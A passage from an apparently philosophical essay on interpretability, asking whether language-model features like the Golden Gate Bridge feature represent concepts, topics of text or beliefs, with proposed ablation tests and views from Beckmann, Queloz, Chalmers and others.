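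To test the third candidate, a researcher could ask the model, "Which is further west, 1. the Golden Gate Bridge or 2. the Brooklyn Bridge? Answer with the number only." The next token is then a digit, so if the feature only promotes words like "San Francisco", switching it off shouldn't matter. If the model uses the feature to keep track of what the question is about, switching it off should make the answer less reliable, and by more than switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength does. That result would be good evidence against the third candidate, but the lack of any change would be weaker evidence for it, because other features might carry the same information. Goel and colleagues' two features for green gave different results in a test of this kind.

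Separating the bridge from text about it is harder. Suppose most writers wrongly said the bridge opened in 1935, while a few reliable sources gave the correct year, 1937. If a feature led the model to say 1935, the answer would be wrong but would match most of the texts, so we couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the feature represents the bridge or the texts. We would have to find out which correspondence the model relies on. To do so, researchers could adapt the experiment Williams proposed with capital cities, using many landmarks for which the usual claim is false.

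The feature's neighbours give a small hint about what it represents. The Isle of Skye is about 8,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so its feature is presumably a neighbour because people write about both places as tourist destinations. That fits a feature for a topic in text, but it also fits a concept of the bridge, since people who have been there think of it as a tourist attraction too.

A text-only model can't be tested with photographs. The case that its feature represents the bridge, rather than text about the bridge, would rest almost entirely on the third test and the model's training history.

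### Concepts, summaries and beliefs

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz defend the view that features are concepts. They think a model has conceptual understanding of something when it forms a feature that connects the thing's diverse manifestations. The bridge feature fits this criterion well because it connects an English name, a Chinese name and a photograph. The criterion also sensibly excludes features that connect things only through their spelling, such as the "Stark" feature in a random network, which connects a city to a superhero, and the "coff" feature, which connects coffee to coffins.

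The criterion identifies which inputs the model treats alike, and this is much of what people expect from a concept. But those inputs can have several things in common, and the criterion doesn't settle which of them the feature is about. The name, the translation and the photograph all mention or show the bridge, but they are also all inputs after which the model might write "San Francisco". Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the feature's role in the rest of the model determines what it is about. They do distinguish further kinds of understanding, in which a model connects its features to record facts or finds a principle behind the facts.

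Other researchers doubt that a model's computation consists of features with names. Lewis Smith calls the view that it does the strong feature hypothesis, and argued in a 2024 post that it could be wrong. Dennett's example of a chess program illustrates the worry. The designer of a rival program complained that the program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful and accurate description of its play, but the tendency came from many rules working together, and no part of the program represented it.

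Some of Anthropic's findings fit this doubt. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. They think the rest exist and that a larger autoencoder would find them. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion active features. But they also point out that a model can identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York state. If models often do this, many of the concepts they use have no feature of their own.

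The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. Nobody has shown that there is a correct number, so it is hard to treat the features as the model's own list of concepts, though the larger autoencoders may reveal finer distinctions that were already in the model.

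A more cautious option is to use labels as summaries. "Golden Gate Bridge" would then be short for the prediction that the feature will be active on certain inputs and push the output in a certain direction. Frances Egan takes a similar view of neuroscience. She regards content as a gloss that helps researchers explain a computation but isn't part of it. Ronge and colleagues cite Anthropic's advice to treat automated labels as hypotheses, and they would like the field to focus less on interpreting internal states and more on predicting and controlling output.

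Treating a label as a summary of past tests is reasonable for most labels today, and it avoids the problem of rival contents. If two labels lead to the same predictions, a researcher can use whichever is shorter. But a summary of past tests gives little reason for confidence about situations unlike them. Somebody who had tested the "coff" feature only on texts about drinks could have summarized those results very well and still had no reason to expect the feature to activate on texts about funerals. A correct claim about content would specify what the feature is supposed to track, so researchers could use it to choose new cases to test.

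David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even a feature for a concept isn't a belief. A belief is an attitude to a proposition, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. The concept "Golden Gate Bridge" isn't a proposition, because it can't be true or false. A feature for it might be equally active on "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Oakland", "The Golden Gate Bridge is not in Oakland" and "Is the Golden Gate Bridge in Oakland?" Somebody monitoring the feature would know the subject but not what the model took to be true. Chalmers wants methods that find a system's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence, and he thinks current methods are far from doing so.

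His point is in some tension with Harding's third condition. If a feature can misrepresent something, its activity must amount to more than a concept alone. For the bridge feature, it might amount to the proposition "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge", which can be false. That proposition is about the input, not the bridge's location or appearance.

Another feature that Templeton and colleagues studied comes closer to a belief. It was active on a misspelled variable in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When they turned it up on correct code, the model reported an error that wasn't there. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. "This code contains an error" can be true or false, so the feature's name is at least the kind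 of thing that can be believed. The model behaved as if it were true when the feature was turned up, and as if it were false when the feature was turned down. Whether that makes it a belief depends on what else a belief requires.
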